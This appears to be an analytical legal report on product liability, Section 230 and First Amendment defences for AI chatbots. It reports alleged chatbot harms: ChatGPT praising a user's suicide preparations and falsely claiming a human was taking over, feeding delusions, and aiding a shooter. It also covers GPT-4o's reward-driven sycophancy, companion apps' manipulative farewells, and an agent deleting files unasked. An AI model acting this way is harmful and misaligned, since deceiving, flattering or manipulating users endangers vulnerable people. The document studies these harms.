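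One of the five was Zane Shamblin, who was 23. According to McGuireWoods (2025), his parents allege that ChatGPT praised his preparations during a four-hour exchange just before his death. They also allege that it displayed a message saying it was handing him over to a human when no human was there. That message may be easier to treat as a defect than flattery, because it was a true-or-false statement about what the product could do.

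On 3 February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy agreed to coordinate the eight cases and four later ones as a single proceeding, known as JCCP 5431. OpenAI supported the request, while the Raines opposed it. Murphy paused every case, including arguments about whether the complaints state a valid claim, until a judge was appointed to run the proceeding. The Mondaq article reports that the court in Raine has not resolved duty, defect or causation, and there appears to be no later published ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product. The plaintiffs' lawyers continue to file suits, and in October Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more in San Francisco, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

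One of the coordinated cases concerns the death of someone who was not the chatbot's user. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT fed his delusions. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* describes two suits, a state case centred on her death and a federal case centred on his.

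OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss the suit over Soelberg's death or wait for the state court. Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026. According to the Daily Journal (2026), he found "substantial doubt" that the state case would settle every issue in the federal one. Courthouse News adds that he accused OpenAI of repeatedly misstating the law. The family can therefore continue in both courts, but Seeborg did not rule on whether ChatGPT was defective.

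Adams's case may be the more important one for AI law. She was not part of the conversation with ChatGPT, so she did not agree to OpenAI's terms of use through it and cannot be accused of misusing the product. Strict liability can protect bystanders like her. The federal social media order quotes a 1973 New York decision under which a manufacturer can be liable to "an innocent bystander, without proof of negligence". If courts apply that rule to chatbots, liability would extend to people outside the conversation.

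### OpenAI's defences and the Florida State University suits

OpenAI's defences are roughly that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product, that it was misused, and that it did not cause the harm. If ChatGPT is a service, the strict-liability claims fail, though the negligence claims survive, as they did in K.G.M. The service defence looks weaker for a chatbot than for a lawyer or a doctor. SCOCAblog argues that services usually involve human judgment applied to one customer, while an app is an automated system that a company distributes to everyone. OpenAI can answer that ChatGPT, unlike autoplay, tailors each reply to the person asking.

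OpenAI's November 2025 answer to the Raines' lawsuit centers on misuse. The company said that Adam had broken its terms, which required under-18s to have a parent's permission and barred users from bypassing its safeguards, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. But a manufacturer generally has to allow for foreseeable misuse, and it is easy to foresee a teenager ignoring the terms of use. The referrals support both sides, because they show that a safeguard was working but also that the system repeatedly detected the danger and continued the conversation.

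The law does not require plaintiffs to prove that a chatbot was the only cause of a suicide. The K.G.M. jury needed to find only that negligence was a "substantial factor" in the harm. OpenAI can still make a serious argument that suicide has many causes and that a person may have been in crisis long before opening the app. But families suing over a chatbot have better evidence than people suing over a feed, because the log contains the exact words and time of each message.

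The suits over the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, in which two people died, depend more heavily on causation. The widow of one victim sued OpenAI in May 2026. *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* (Martin, 2026) reports that state authorities had said ChatGPT gave the gunman information about guns and ammunition, and about when and where he would find the most victims. Her complaint, which CyberScoop quotes, calls ChatGPT's "unsafe product conditions" a substantial factor in the harm. Florida sued on 1 June, accusing OpenAI of aiding and abetting mass shooters. NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses* describes that suit as the first of its kind by a state. Two more victims sued in July.

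OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is not a product. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, it also argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm* quotes a company statement that ChatGPT gave "factual responses" and was not responsible for the crime. American law doesn't usually require people to warn of someone else's crimes unless they have a special relationship with that person, as therapists do with their patients in some states. The defence is therefore stronger here than in Raine. The claim that OpenAI could not have known is weaker, because the company monitors accounts for violence, as it did before the school shooting in Canada. How much its systems had detected in Florida is a question of fact.

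These cases are also a poor test of liability for alignment failures. If the gunman asked for help with a plan and got it, that was misuse, and the complaint is about weak safeguards. If ChatGPT pushed him towards violence, as some of the plaintiffs allege, that would look more like an alignment failure.

### What would a safer model have been?

A plaintiff who sues over autoplay can point to an obvious alternative, the same app with autoplay off. In the social media cases, plaintiffs proposed age checks, parental controls and default time limits. For a behaviour a chatbot has learned, such as flattery, someone has to work out what the safer design would have been and whether it would have prevented the plaintiff's injury.

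An earlier version of the same model is the most concrete candidate for an alternative design. The company has already built and sold it, so it is clearly feasible, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o in April 2025 after complaints about flattery. If the company had kept the old version, an expert could run the same messages through both and compare the replies. The company could answer that the old version was worse in other ways, for example that it flattered people less but made more mistakes about medicine, and the risk-benefit test would take that into account.

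Replaying a conversation is also difficult. A model's answers vary between runs, so the expert would need hundreds of runs. These would also diverge from the real conversation, because the user would have typed something else if the first reply had been different. Simulated users can help, but the company's lawyers will point out that they might not respond as the person who died would have.

Courts have faced a similar problem with toxic chemicals. Many accept that if exposure more than doubled the risk of an illness, it more likely than not caused a given case. Suppose the newer model encourages self-harm in 5 of every 1,000 test conversations and the older one in 1. Four of the five bad conversations would not have happened with the older model, so the chance that the newer design made the difference is 4/5, or 80%. If the older model did so in 3, the chance would be 2/5, or 40%, and the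 plaintiff would not meet the usual "more likely than not" standard. This assumes that the tests resemble the real conversation, which both sides would dispute.

The plaintiffs could instead propose that the software end or interrupt a conversation when it becomes dangerous. Shamblin's parents make a version of this argument when they complain that ChatGPT stayed engaged with suicidal users. Engineers can add a cut-off without retraining the model, and a cut-off closely resembles the timers that the federal court accepted as part of a product. It would help where safeguards weaken over a long session. But a user can start a new chat, and cutting off a person in crisis may be dangerous unless the software connects them to someone who can help. A cut-off also wouldn't prevent a model from flattering users in the first few messages.

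Changing the rewards in training would address the cause most directly. The developer could have rewarded answers that corrected users and given less weight to answers that users liked. To prove that this would have worked, an expert would have to train a model that way. Training a frontier model from scratch is unrealistic for a lawsuit because it costs far more than most claims are worth. Repeating only the later stage of training is much cheaper but would require access to the company's weights and data.

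The best evidence may therefore be the developer's own comparisons. Companies train several candidate versions before a release and test them against one another. If one candidate flattered people much less in those tests and was about as useful, but the company released another because users spent more time with it, the plaintiff would have her alternative design. If the company never measured flattery, she could still argue that it was negligent not to.

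In California, once a plaintiff shows that a product's design caused her injury, the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. A jury that can't tell whether different rewards would have worked should therefore find for the plaintiff. In a state that requires the plaintiff to prove a reasonable alternative design, the same uncertainty would defeat her claim.

The consumer-expectations test avoids the issue because it requires no alternative design. Most people would probably say they do not expect a homework assistant to help a teenager plan his death. But Kuhl rejected both defect tests for social media because everyone uses it differently, and that objection applies even more to chatbots. SCOCAblog replies that a hammer is the same product whatever its owner builds with it. This is a good answer for endless scrolling, which works the same way for every user.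 It is less convincing for an assistant that changes how it talks to a user based on its memory of her, although an expert can still measure a general tendency across many users.

A plaintiff might also try to avoid the problem by calling the behaviour a manufacturing defect. The Restatement defines this as a departure from the intended design, however careful the maker was, and an alignment failure is by definition a departure from what somebody intended. A developer's published rules for its model could serve as evidence of the intended design. But every copy of the model has the same weights, so the plaintiff can't compare a defective copy with a sound one. Courts would probably treat a fault in every copy as a design defect, though the manufacturing-defect argument is stronger where a company has published precise rules and its model breaks them.

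Failure to warn is the easiest claim to prove, because the missing safeguard is only a sentence or two of text. On the K.G.M. forms, the jurors had to decide whether the company should have known of the danger, whether users would have missed it and whether a reasonable company would have warned them. A developer that learned of a harmful tendency after release could face the same questions. But a warning does little for someone who already believes the chatbot is conscious and loves him, and a developer could satisfy the duty to warn without making the model safer.

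### Where mock jurors put the blame

Even when the legal issues are clear, jurors may blame the AI system itself, and no court can make it pay. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how people reassign that blame. The researchers gave each of 199 Americans recruited online two of four invented cases, about a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and lost business data. Participants divided fault by percentage among the victim, the company that deployed the AI system, the person using it and the system itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

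Of the 190 participants who passed the checks on both cases, 69 (36%) blamed the AI system in at least one. They gave 97 verdicts that put some blame on the AI system. In 71 of these (73%), they moved part of the AI system's share to the victim, the user or both when they could no longer blame it. In a case worth $100,000, each percentage point of blame that moves to the victim can cost her $1,000.

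The 73% figure rests on a demanding standard, under which anything less than a full transfer to the company counts as leakage. Some participants may have scaled up everyone's share in proportion. When the researchers allowed for that, the victim or the user received extra blame in 26 of 95 verdicts, or 27%. All participants went through the same two stages in the same order, so some of the change could also come from people reconsidering their first answers.

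One answer about the lost data is especially relevant to agents. The participant gave 65% of the fault to the AI system, which had deleted the files without asking anyone, and none to the company behind it, because the company "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". A juror who reasoned this way would help the company's defence. But the participants read a short description alone, without hearing from lawyers or experts or deliberating with other jurors, and a real trial would include much more evidence about what the company did.

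In the final stage, the researchers taught some participants legal rules under which a small change in fault makes a large difference to who pays, such as contributory negligence, which prevents a victim who is even slightly at fault from recovering anything. Learning these rules rarely changed participants' verdicts in a way that altered the outcome. The researchers therefore suggest joint and several liability for anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care, so that a victim could collect everything she is owed from any defendant at fault. This would protect her if the user had no money, but it would not restore the share of damages she lost because jurors shifted blame to her.

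The K.G.M. jurors could not assign any responsibility to the user, because their damages form divided it only between Meta and YouTube. The form's wording could matter a good deal in a chatbot trial, particularly if OpenAI asks for a line that lets jurors assign the user a share.

### The European directive and the AI LEAD Act

The European Union has settled by legislation much of what American courts are still deciding. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It defines software as a product, whether it runs on a phone or a remote server, and treats an AI developer as a manufacturer. An injured person does not have to prove negligence. The directive covers physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data.

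A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. This is closer to California's consumer-expectations test than to its risk-utility test, so the claimant need not produce an alternative design. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after release. A developer can't escape liability by showing that the product was safe when sold if a later update under its control caused the defect. This addresses the problem of models that change after approval.

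The directive also eases the burden of proof. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company fails to do so. If the technology's complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume it once the claimant shows that it is likely. For a family trying to prove why a model behaved as it did, these rules could matter more than the change in the definition of a product.

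Developers are still not liable if scientific and technical knowledge, while the product was under their control, did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Member states can limit this defence. It might cover a new kind of model behaviour, but it should not cover sycophancy, which researchers have measured for years.

The directive excludes some of the harms in the earlier examples. The man who quits his job after three months of flattery has lost money, but he has no claim unless he suffered a recognised illness. A company whose server an agent has broken into has no claim either, because only individuals can claim, and they cannot claim for property used only for business.

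U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would define AI systems as products and let individuals, state attorneys general and the federal government sue developers over defective design and failure to warn. It would bar developers from using contract terms to take away those rights. A business that deploys another company's model would be liable if it substantially modifies or deliberately misuses the model. Nguyen and colleagues note that no American jurisdiction has yet enacted strict liability for AI products.

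The bill would settle whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, a question that has taken up much of the effort in these cases. Courts would still have to decide whether a model that flatters its users was defective and what a careful developer should have done about it. The European presumptions address that problem more directly, but courts have yet to show how readily they will apply them to a chatbot.

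## Platform immunity and free speech as defences in the United States

A company facing a suit over its chatbot can try to end the case before the court considers whether the product was defective. American social media companies have defended themselves mostly with Section 230, which protects services that carry other people's posts, and the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict or punish speech. The First Amendment applies to private suits too, because a court that awards damages for speech is using government power. AI developers have a much weaker claim to Section 230 than social media companies did, but they may have a stronger free-speech defence.

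### The three elements of Section 230

Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta* lists three things a company must show to be immune under Section 230: it provides or uses an "interactive computer service", the claim against it would treat it as the publisher or speaker of some information, and another "information content provider" supplied that information.

Almost any online service meets the first element, because the statute covers services that give multiple users access to a server. Instagram's feed, Google's search page and ChatGPT would all qualify.

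The second element depends on the plaintiff's complaint. Courts have generally treated ranking and recommending posts as part of publishing them, and a libel suit over a search summary or a chatbot's answer plainly treats the company as a publisher. Complaints about design have sometimes avoided immunity. The law firm Quinn Emanuel cites *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), in which parents sued over a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed. In Massachusetts, the court let the claims about Instagram's design features go ahead. A suit over a chatbot's lack of a time limit would probably count as a design complaint too. A complaint about flattery is harder to classify, because flattery harms the user only through what the chatbot writes.

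A feed usually meets the third element, since other people wrote the posts. But in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that TikTok's recommendations were its own expression. Hilbert (2026) notes in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* that the appeals courts remain split. A traditional search page, which links to other sites and copies a line or two from each, is in much the same position as a feed. But when a search engine puts an AI-written summary above the links, its own model writes the sentences. A developer whose assistant answers purely from its training can't even name an outside source for the answer.

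### Whether the user or the web supplied the answer

Section 230 defines an information content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information. A developer can therefore lose protection even if it shares responsibility with the user, which is why most commentators think generated text does not satisfy the third element. Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, agrees, according to Reason. Graham Ryan, a lawyer whose work appears in The Regulatory Review's *Section 230 and AI-Driven Platforms* (2026), also agrees and predicts that courts will deny immunity wherever the AI materially contributes to the content.

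Since soon after ChatGPT appeared, a minority has argued that Section 230 should protect generative AI. Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools* (2023) is an early example. One argument is that the user's prompt can be the source of the harmful content. If a man asks for a poem accusing his neighbour of theft, the accusation is his. On this view, the chatbot's text box resembles the blank comments box in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com*, a case about a flat-sharing site. Villanueva's *Section 230 After '@Grok Is This True?'* (2026) explains that the Ninth Circuit protected the box because the site did not tell users what to write in it. The court did not protect the site's questionnaire, which made users answer discriminatory questions.

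The prompt argument is strongest for misuse, where the user supplies the harmful idea. It is much weaker for an alignment failure, because the harmful idea comes from the model. For example, a man may ask only whether his business plan is sound, and the model may tell him that it is brilliant and that his friends are jealous.

A second argument is that when an assistant retrieves and accurately quotes a newspaper's false claim, the newspaper supplied the claim. The statute also covers software that can "digest" content, which seems to include summarizing it. This argument is respectable when the mistake was already in the source, but it fails when the model combines two accurate reports into a false one. Villanueva compares this to *Henderson v. The Source for Public Data*, in which the Fourth Circuit refused protection to a company whose own processing of public records had allegedly introduced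 the errors. A German court has reached a similar result without Section 230. According to Techdirt's *Liability stories*, Google's AI summaries confused two Munich publishers with disreputable companies and drew connections that appeared in none of the linked pages. The court treated the summary as Google's own content.

A developer could argue that every answer rearranges text that other people wrote. In response, Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* cites the law professor Eugene Volokh, who argues that people also speak by rearranging words they have come across, and that this doesn't excuse their libels.

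Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* bases part of its argument for extending Section 230 to generative AI on *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), where the Supreme Court described Twitter's recommendation algorithm as passive and indifferent to content. The comparison is weak because *Taamneh* was decided under anti-terrorism law and the algorithm passed on posts that other people had written.

### The rulings so far

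The closest thing to a ruling on generated text is *Bouck v. Meta*, a case about fraudulent advertisements for Chinese penny stocks. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, describes how scammers allegedly used a Meta tool that generates new text and images to promote an advertiser's message. In March 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg, who is also handling the federal suit over Stein-Erik Soelberg's death, refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. He accepted that the tool would not have produced the wording without "inspiration from the scammers", but considered the wording "still the creation of Meta". On the same day he dismissed a companion case, *Suddeth v. Meta*, because those plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements.

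Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at the firm Katten, call the *Bouck* reasoning unprecedented in the Ninth Circuit, but it is still one trial judge's view of unproven allegations. In June, Seeborg dismissed the plaintiffs' suit after all. He reasoned that if Meta had helped write the false statements, the case was really one of securities fraud, and a federal statute bars class actions that bring such claims under state law.

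Other cases have gone ahead without settling whether Section 230 protects a chatbot's answers. In July 2026 a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck's suit against Google proceed over false accusations by its Bard chatbot. According to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), the judge relied on ordinary defamation precedents at this stage. Character.AI never raised Section 230 in Megan Garcia's case, which a commentator in Fortune (2025) took as a sign that the company did not expect the defence to work. No federal appeals court appears to have decided the question.

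The defence has also lost some of its practical value. Techdirt's *Section 230 stories* reports that in August 2026 the Ninth Circuit called Section 230 a defence to liability rather than an immunity from being sued. Platforms valued Section 230 largely because it ended cases early, before the expense of handing over documents. A developer that might win on Section 230 after two years of litigation has much less reason to rely on it.

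### What the First Amendment allows

A state can regulate conduct and product design fairly freely, even when the product carries speech. A newspaper's printing presses, for example, have to meet safety standards. But if a law restricts speech, courts demand a stronger justification, and how strong depends on the kind of restriction.

| Level of review | When courts use it | What the state must show |
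|---|---|---|
| Rational basis | The law regulates conduct or design and does not restrict speech | A legitimate aim and a reasonable connection to it |
| Intermediate scrutiny | The law burdens speech without regard to its content, or regulates commercial speech such as advertising | An important aim, without restricting much more speech than necessary |
| Strict scrutiny | The law depends on what the speech says | A compelling aim and the least restrictive way of achieving it |

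Laws rarely survive strict scrutiny, and laws that favour one opinion over another (viewpoint discrimination) almost never do. Some speech, including fraud, defamation and incitement to imminent violence, has little or no protection.

The First Amendment also protects people who want to receive speech. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people send in a card before the post office would deliver foreign communist propaganda. The Court relied on the rights of the Americans who wanted to read it. Chatbot users might likewise have a right to receive a model's output, even if the model has no rights and nobody at the company chose the words.

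### Design codes and age checks in court

*NetChoice v. Bonta* shows how courts can treat a safety rule as a regulation of speech. NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, sued over California's design code in December 2022, and a federal judge blocked the whole law in September 2023. In August 2024 the Ninth Circuit upheld only the part of the order that covered impact assessments, which required companies to report whether children might see harmful content and to plan how to reduce that risk. The court thought California was making companies express opinions about controversial content and act as the state's censors. It told the trial judge to reconsider the rest of the order.

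She blocked the whole law again in March 2025, partly because she found terms such as "materially detrimental" to children too vague. A year later the Ninth Circuit narrowed that order too, allowing California to enforce the requirements for age estimation and protective defaults but not those for impact assessments. These rulings are preliminary.

Mandatory impact assessments would probably be even more vulnerable to a free speech challenge for a chatbot than for a feed. The serious risks of a general-purpose assistant come from what it writes, so an honest assessment has to discuss content. A state could require an assessment of only memory, notifications and session length with less legal risk, but would learn little about sycophancy from it.

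States have had more success with age checks. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld by six votes to three a Texas law that makes websites verify visitors' ages if more than a third of their material is sexual and harmful to minors. The majority applied intermediate scrutiny, reasoning that a state may keep minors from material they have no right to see and that the burden on adults of proving their age is incidental. The dissenters would have applied strict scrutiny because adults have a right to see the material.

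The decision supports age checks for a chatbot that mainly produces pornography. It offers less support for checks on ChatGPT as a whole, because a 15-year-old has a right to read most of what an assistant writes. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors and refused to let states create new categories of speech that are off limits to children. A law like the GUARD Act, which would bar minors from companion chatbots, would have to overcome that precedent.

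The Texas app-store act raised the same problem on a larger scale, since it applies to nearly every app. Judge Robert Pitman, who blocked it in December 2025, compared it to requiring a bookshop to check every customer's age at the door and get a parent's permission before a teenager could enter or buy anything. He applied strict scrutiny, partly because the act exempts some apps according to what they offer. The Fifth Circuit judges who let Texas enforce the act treated it as at most a regulation of commercial speech, which gets intermediate scrutiny. The bookshop comparison seems to fit an AI assistant better than a torch app, because a teenager who can't download ChatGPT loses access to much lawful information. Even if Texas wins the appeal, the commercial-speech reasoning concerns the sale of apps, so it would not obviously help a state that wanted to regulate a chatbot's answers.

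### Whether a chatbot's output is speech

Character.AI relied mainly on the speech defence against Garcia. According to Mondaq's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment?*, the company argued that it could assert its users' rights and that the chatbot's output was expressive speech they had a right to receive. Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) reports that the company also compared its characters to those in video games.

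Judge Anne Conway let the company rely on its users' rights, but declined at that early stage to rule that the chatbot's output was speech. She thought the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model were speech. Akin Gump's title makes the ruling sound more final than it was. Conway did not hold that the output was unprotected, and the case settled before she returned to the question.

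FIRE, a free-speech organisation, objected that her ruling broke with a long tradition of extending the First Amendment to new media. Its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) argued that people now use AI to communicate, find information and create knowledge. This seems right but incomplete. If chatbot output had no protection at all, a state could forbid assistants to criticise its governor, and it would be odd if citizens who wanted to read the criticism had no grounds to object.

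TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, had filed a brief on the other side before the hearing. It argued that a model produces text by statistical methods, without human intent or expressive purpose, and that copyright law already refuses to protect works that no human made. The copyright comparison is weaker than the point about intent, because copyright exists to reward authors and so requires one, whereas the First Amendment also protects readers. On intent, Hilbert describes "speech certainty", a test by the scholars Austin and Levy under which words are a person's speech only if that person knows what they are saying when they say it. A developer would fail this test because it can't know what its model will write to any particular user.

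Developers do influence a model's answers, though. Hilbert argues that because people choose a model's training goal, data and instructions, its output is a composite of human intentions, and companies should answer for what their models do. A developer could use the same facts to argue that the model's answers reflect editorial judgment, like a newspaper's house style, and therefore deserve protection.

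The listeners' argument does not require identifying a speaker, but it could protect too much. *The Listener's First Amendment*, an article in an undergraduate law review, accepts that a user's right to receive output should trigger review, but warns that the principle could extend to every regulation of any product that produces words. The mushroom-book case, which Tone (2026) uses to introduce the problem in *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, offers one possible limit. The court protected the book's ideas but distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, because a pilot uses a chart much as he would use a compass. On that reasoning, the same model could look like a chart when it calculates a drug dose and, a minute later, more like a book when it talks someone through a divorce.

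### The Florida State University filings

OpenAI is now raising a free speech defence in the suits over the Florida State University shooting, alongside its arguments about foresight and the duty to warn. In autumn 2026 one victim's widow told the federal court that the First Amendment doesn't shield the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

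Much depends on how the judge classifies the events. If the claim is that ChatGPT gave accurate facts about guns and crowds, OpenAI has a good argument, because the law generally protects people who publish such facts. The widow's most useful precedent may be *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), in which an appeals court allowed a suit against the publisher of a manual for contract killers. But that publisher had conceded that it meant to help murderers, and OpenAI has made no such concession. The widow has a stronger argument about OpenAI's conduct apart from ChatGPT's answers, such as how it monitored dangerous accounts and responded to alarms from its systems, because failing to act on a warning is not speech.

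Families of victims of the Canadian school shooting have also sued OpenAI. Miller (2026), in *US suits against OpenAI over Canada mass shooting face First Amendment hurdle*, suggests that their cases could let courts decide definitively whether conversations with a chatbot are protected speech.

### Why the two defences pull against each other

A plaintiff gets around Section 230 by arguing that the harmful words were the company's own, but that argument also helps the company's speech defence. *Anderson v. TikTok* shows this connection for feeds, because the Third Circuit denied immunity on the basis of the Supreme Court's recent statement in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that platforms express themselves when they select and arrange posts. Similarly, in *Bouck*, the allegation that defeated Section 230 later caused the case to fail.

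Social media companies have had to argue that posts are other people's speech and that the arrangement of those posts is their own expression. An AI developer can give up Section 230 immunity and claim the whole answer as its own expression. Its speech defence also bears more directly on the product, because an order that changes how an assistant answers changes the words people receive, whereas an order that makes Instagram turn off autoplay leaves every video available.

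A free speech defence is harder for a developer to use when the case concerns an alignment failure, such as a model that flatters people. A developer that says it never wanted the flattery and was working to stop it can hardly describe the flattery as its own message, but defending it as an editorial choice gives the plaintiff evidence that the behaviour was deliberate. The developer can avoid this problem by relying only on its users' rights as listeners, which may be why the listeners' argument matters more for AI than it did for social media.

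### Whether a rule against flattery targets a design or a viewpoint

Several plaintiffs already describe chatbot flattery as a design choice. In April 2026, a woman sued OpenAI over harassment by her former boyfriend, alleging that ChatGPT had fed his delusions. Her complaint, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026), alleges that the company designed GPT-4o "to never say no". A court that agreed might order OpenAI to reduce the flattery.

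The best argument for the order is that a sycophantic model has no viewpoint to suppress. It will agree with one user that a vaccine is dangerous and with the next that it is safe. Testers can measure this without taking sides by asking the same factual question as users who lean each way and counting how often the answer changes. An order to reduce that number favours neither opinion. *Moody* also leaves room for this argument, because the Supreme Court did not decide whether a feed has First Amendment protection if it responds only to how users behave. A model that has learned to say whatever earns approval arguably responds to users in the same way. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* reports that, after *Moody*, a trial judge in California ruled in *Meta v. Bonta*, a separate case from NetChoice's, that the platforms' algorithms are not protected expression. That ruling is on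 appeal.

OpenAI's best reply would probably come from *Matal v. Tam* (2017). The Supreme Court struck down a ban on trademarks that disparage people, even though the ban protected every group equally, because giving offence is itself a viewpoint. A rule that restricts excessive praise but not harsh criticism looks like the same kind of ban in reverse. Much flattery also concerns questions that facts can't settle. If a woman asks whether her poems are good or whether she should leave her husband, testers have no correct answer to compare with the model's, so an official would have to decide how much encouragement is too much. Some adults also want a model that always encourages them, and they could claim a right to hear it.

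The design argument seems stronger for questions of fact, and OpenAI's argument seems stronger for questions of taste and advice. If a judge ordered that the model's factual answers must not change just because the user has stated an opinion, the order would therefore have a fair chance of facing only intermediate scrutiny. An order not to encourage unrealistic plans would probably face strict scrutiny, although it would more directly address what hurt the man who quit his job.

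Persuasion is harder to regulate than flattery because it is one of the main things the First Amendment protects. A general ban on persuasive chatbots would cover an assistant that talks someone into seeing a doctor. A state could more safely forbid particular deceptions, such as a companion bot claiming to be human to keep a customer paying. Even then, the state would need to show more than a false statement. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, and several justices stressed that the law did not require the lie to have harmed anyone or gained the liar anything.

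## Harm in conversation: flattery, dependence and failing safeguards

A developer that wants to reduce flattery has to know where it comes from, whether courts treat it as a design or a viewpoint. The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, which OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trained and tested the update and why the tests did not stop the release.

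### How approval became flattery in GPT-4o

A developer shapes a chatbot's manner after the model has learned from a huge body of text. The developer first trains the model on examples of ideal answers, written by people or by other models, and then uses reinforcement learning. In this second stage, the model produces answers to a prompt, software scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe and whether users like it. The developer decides how much each signal counts.

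Changing those weights can change which answer wins. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan. A frank answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.4 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If quality counts for 90% of the total and approval for 10%, the frank answer wins by 0.76 to 0.63. If approval's share rises to 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.64, and after enough comparisons like this the model learns to flatter.

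OpenAI's update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked useful alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably made the problem worse because people sometimes favour agreeable answers. Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

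The new version generally did well in automated tests and in A/B tests, in which a small number of users try a new version and the company compares their reactions with other users'. Good A/B results were to be expected, because those tests measured much the same approval that the training had rewarded. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but no test in the release process tracked sycophancy, even though staff had been discussing the risk for a while. OpenAI released the update because users liked it, and later said this was "the wrong call".

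OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday it changed ChatGPT's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the episode.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat bad behaviour, including deception and personality problems, as a reason to block a launch. It also said it would test some updates on volunteers first and announce even subtle changes. App-store rules on parental approval of significant changes would probably have missed this update, because OpenAI expected it to be fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance.

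### How far the comparison with a feed goes

A company that ranks posts by expected clicks or viewing time also optimises for something it can easily measure. In both cases, what users like in the moment may not be good for them.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) tested this for chatbots. In one study, 500 people tried three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one that challenged their views. Most (54.6%) wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, mainly because it made them feel understood and was easy to talk to. In another study, the researchers assigned 1,364 American adults to one of the three chatbots, or to none, for three weeks. By the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. They were slightly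 less satisfied with real-life social contact than people with the neutral chatbot (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7), but spent no less time with others. Because the researchers instructed the chatbot to be sycophantic, the study measures the effects of flattery, not how much ordinary assistants flatter.

The comparison with a social media feed is weaker on motive, because the thumbs-up signal rewarded answers that people liked rather than time on the app. Flattery is also harder to fix. A company can rank angry posts lower tomorrow, but a flattering model can produce new flattery on any subject, including subjects that nobody tested.

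Companion apps are closer to social media feeds because many of them earn more when people stay longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, had GPT-4o pose as a user on six popular companion apps, chat briefly and then say goodbye. Across 1,200 farewells, the apps tried to make the user feel guilty, hinted at a secret or used some other emotional tactic 37% of the time. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. The tactics also made them more inclined to quit the app and to consider the company legally liable, so it's unclear whether manipulation is profitable in the long run.

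That audit recorded the apps' replies, so it could not show whether a company scripted the tactics or the model learned them in training. The difference would matter under the Australian bill, which covers chatbots "designed" to encourage dependence.

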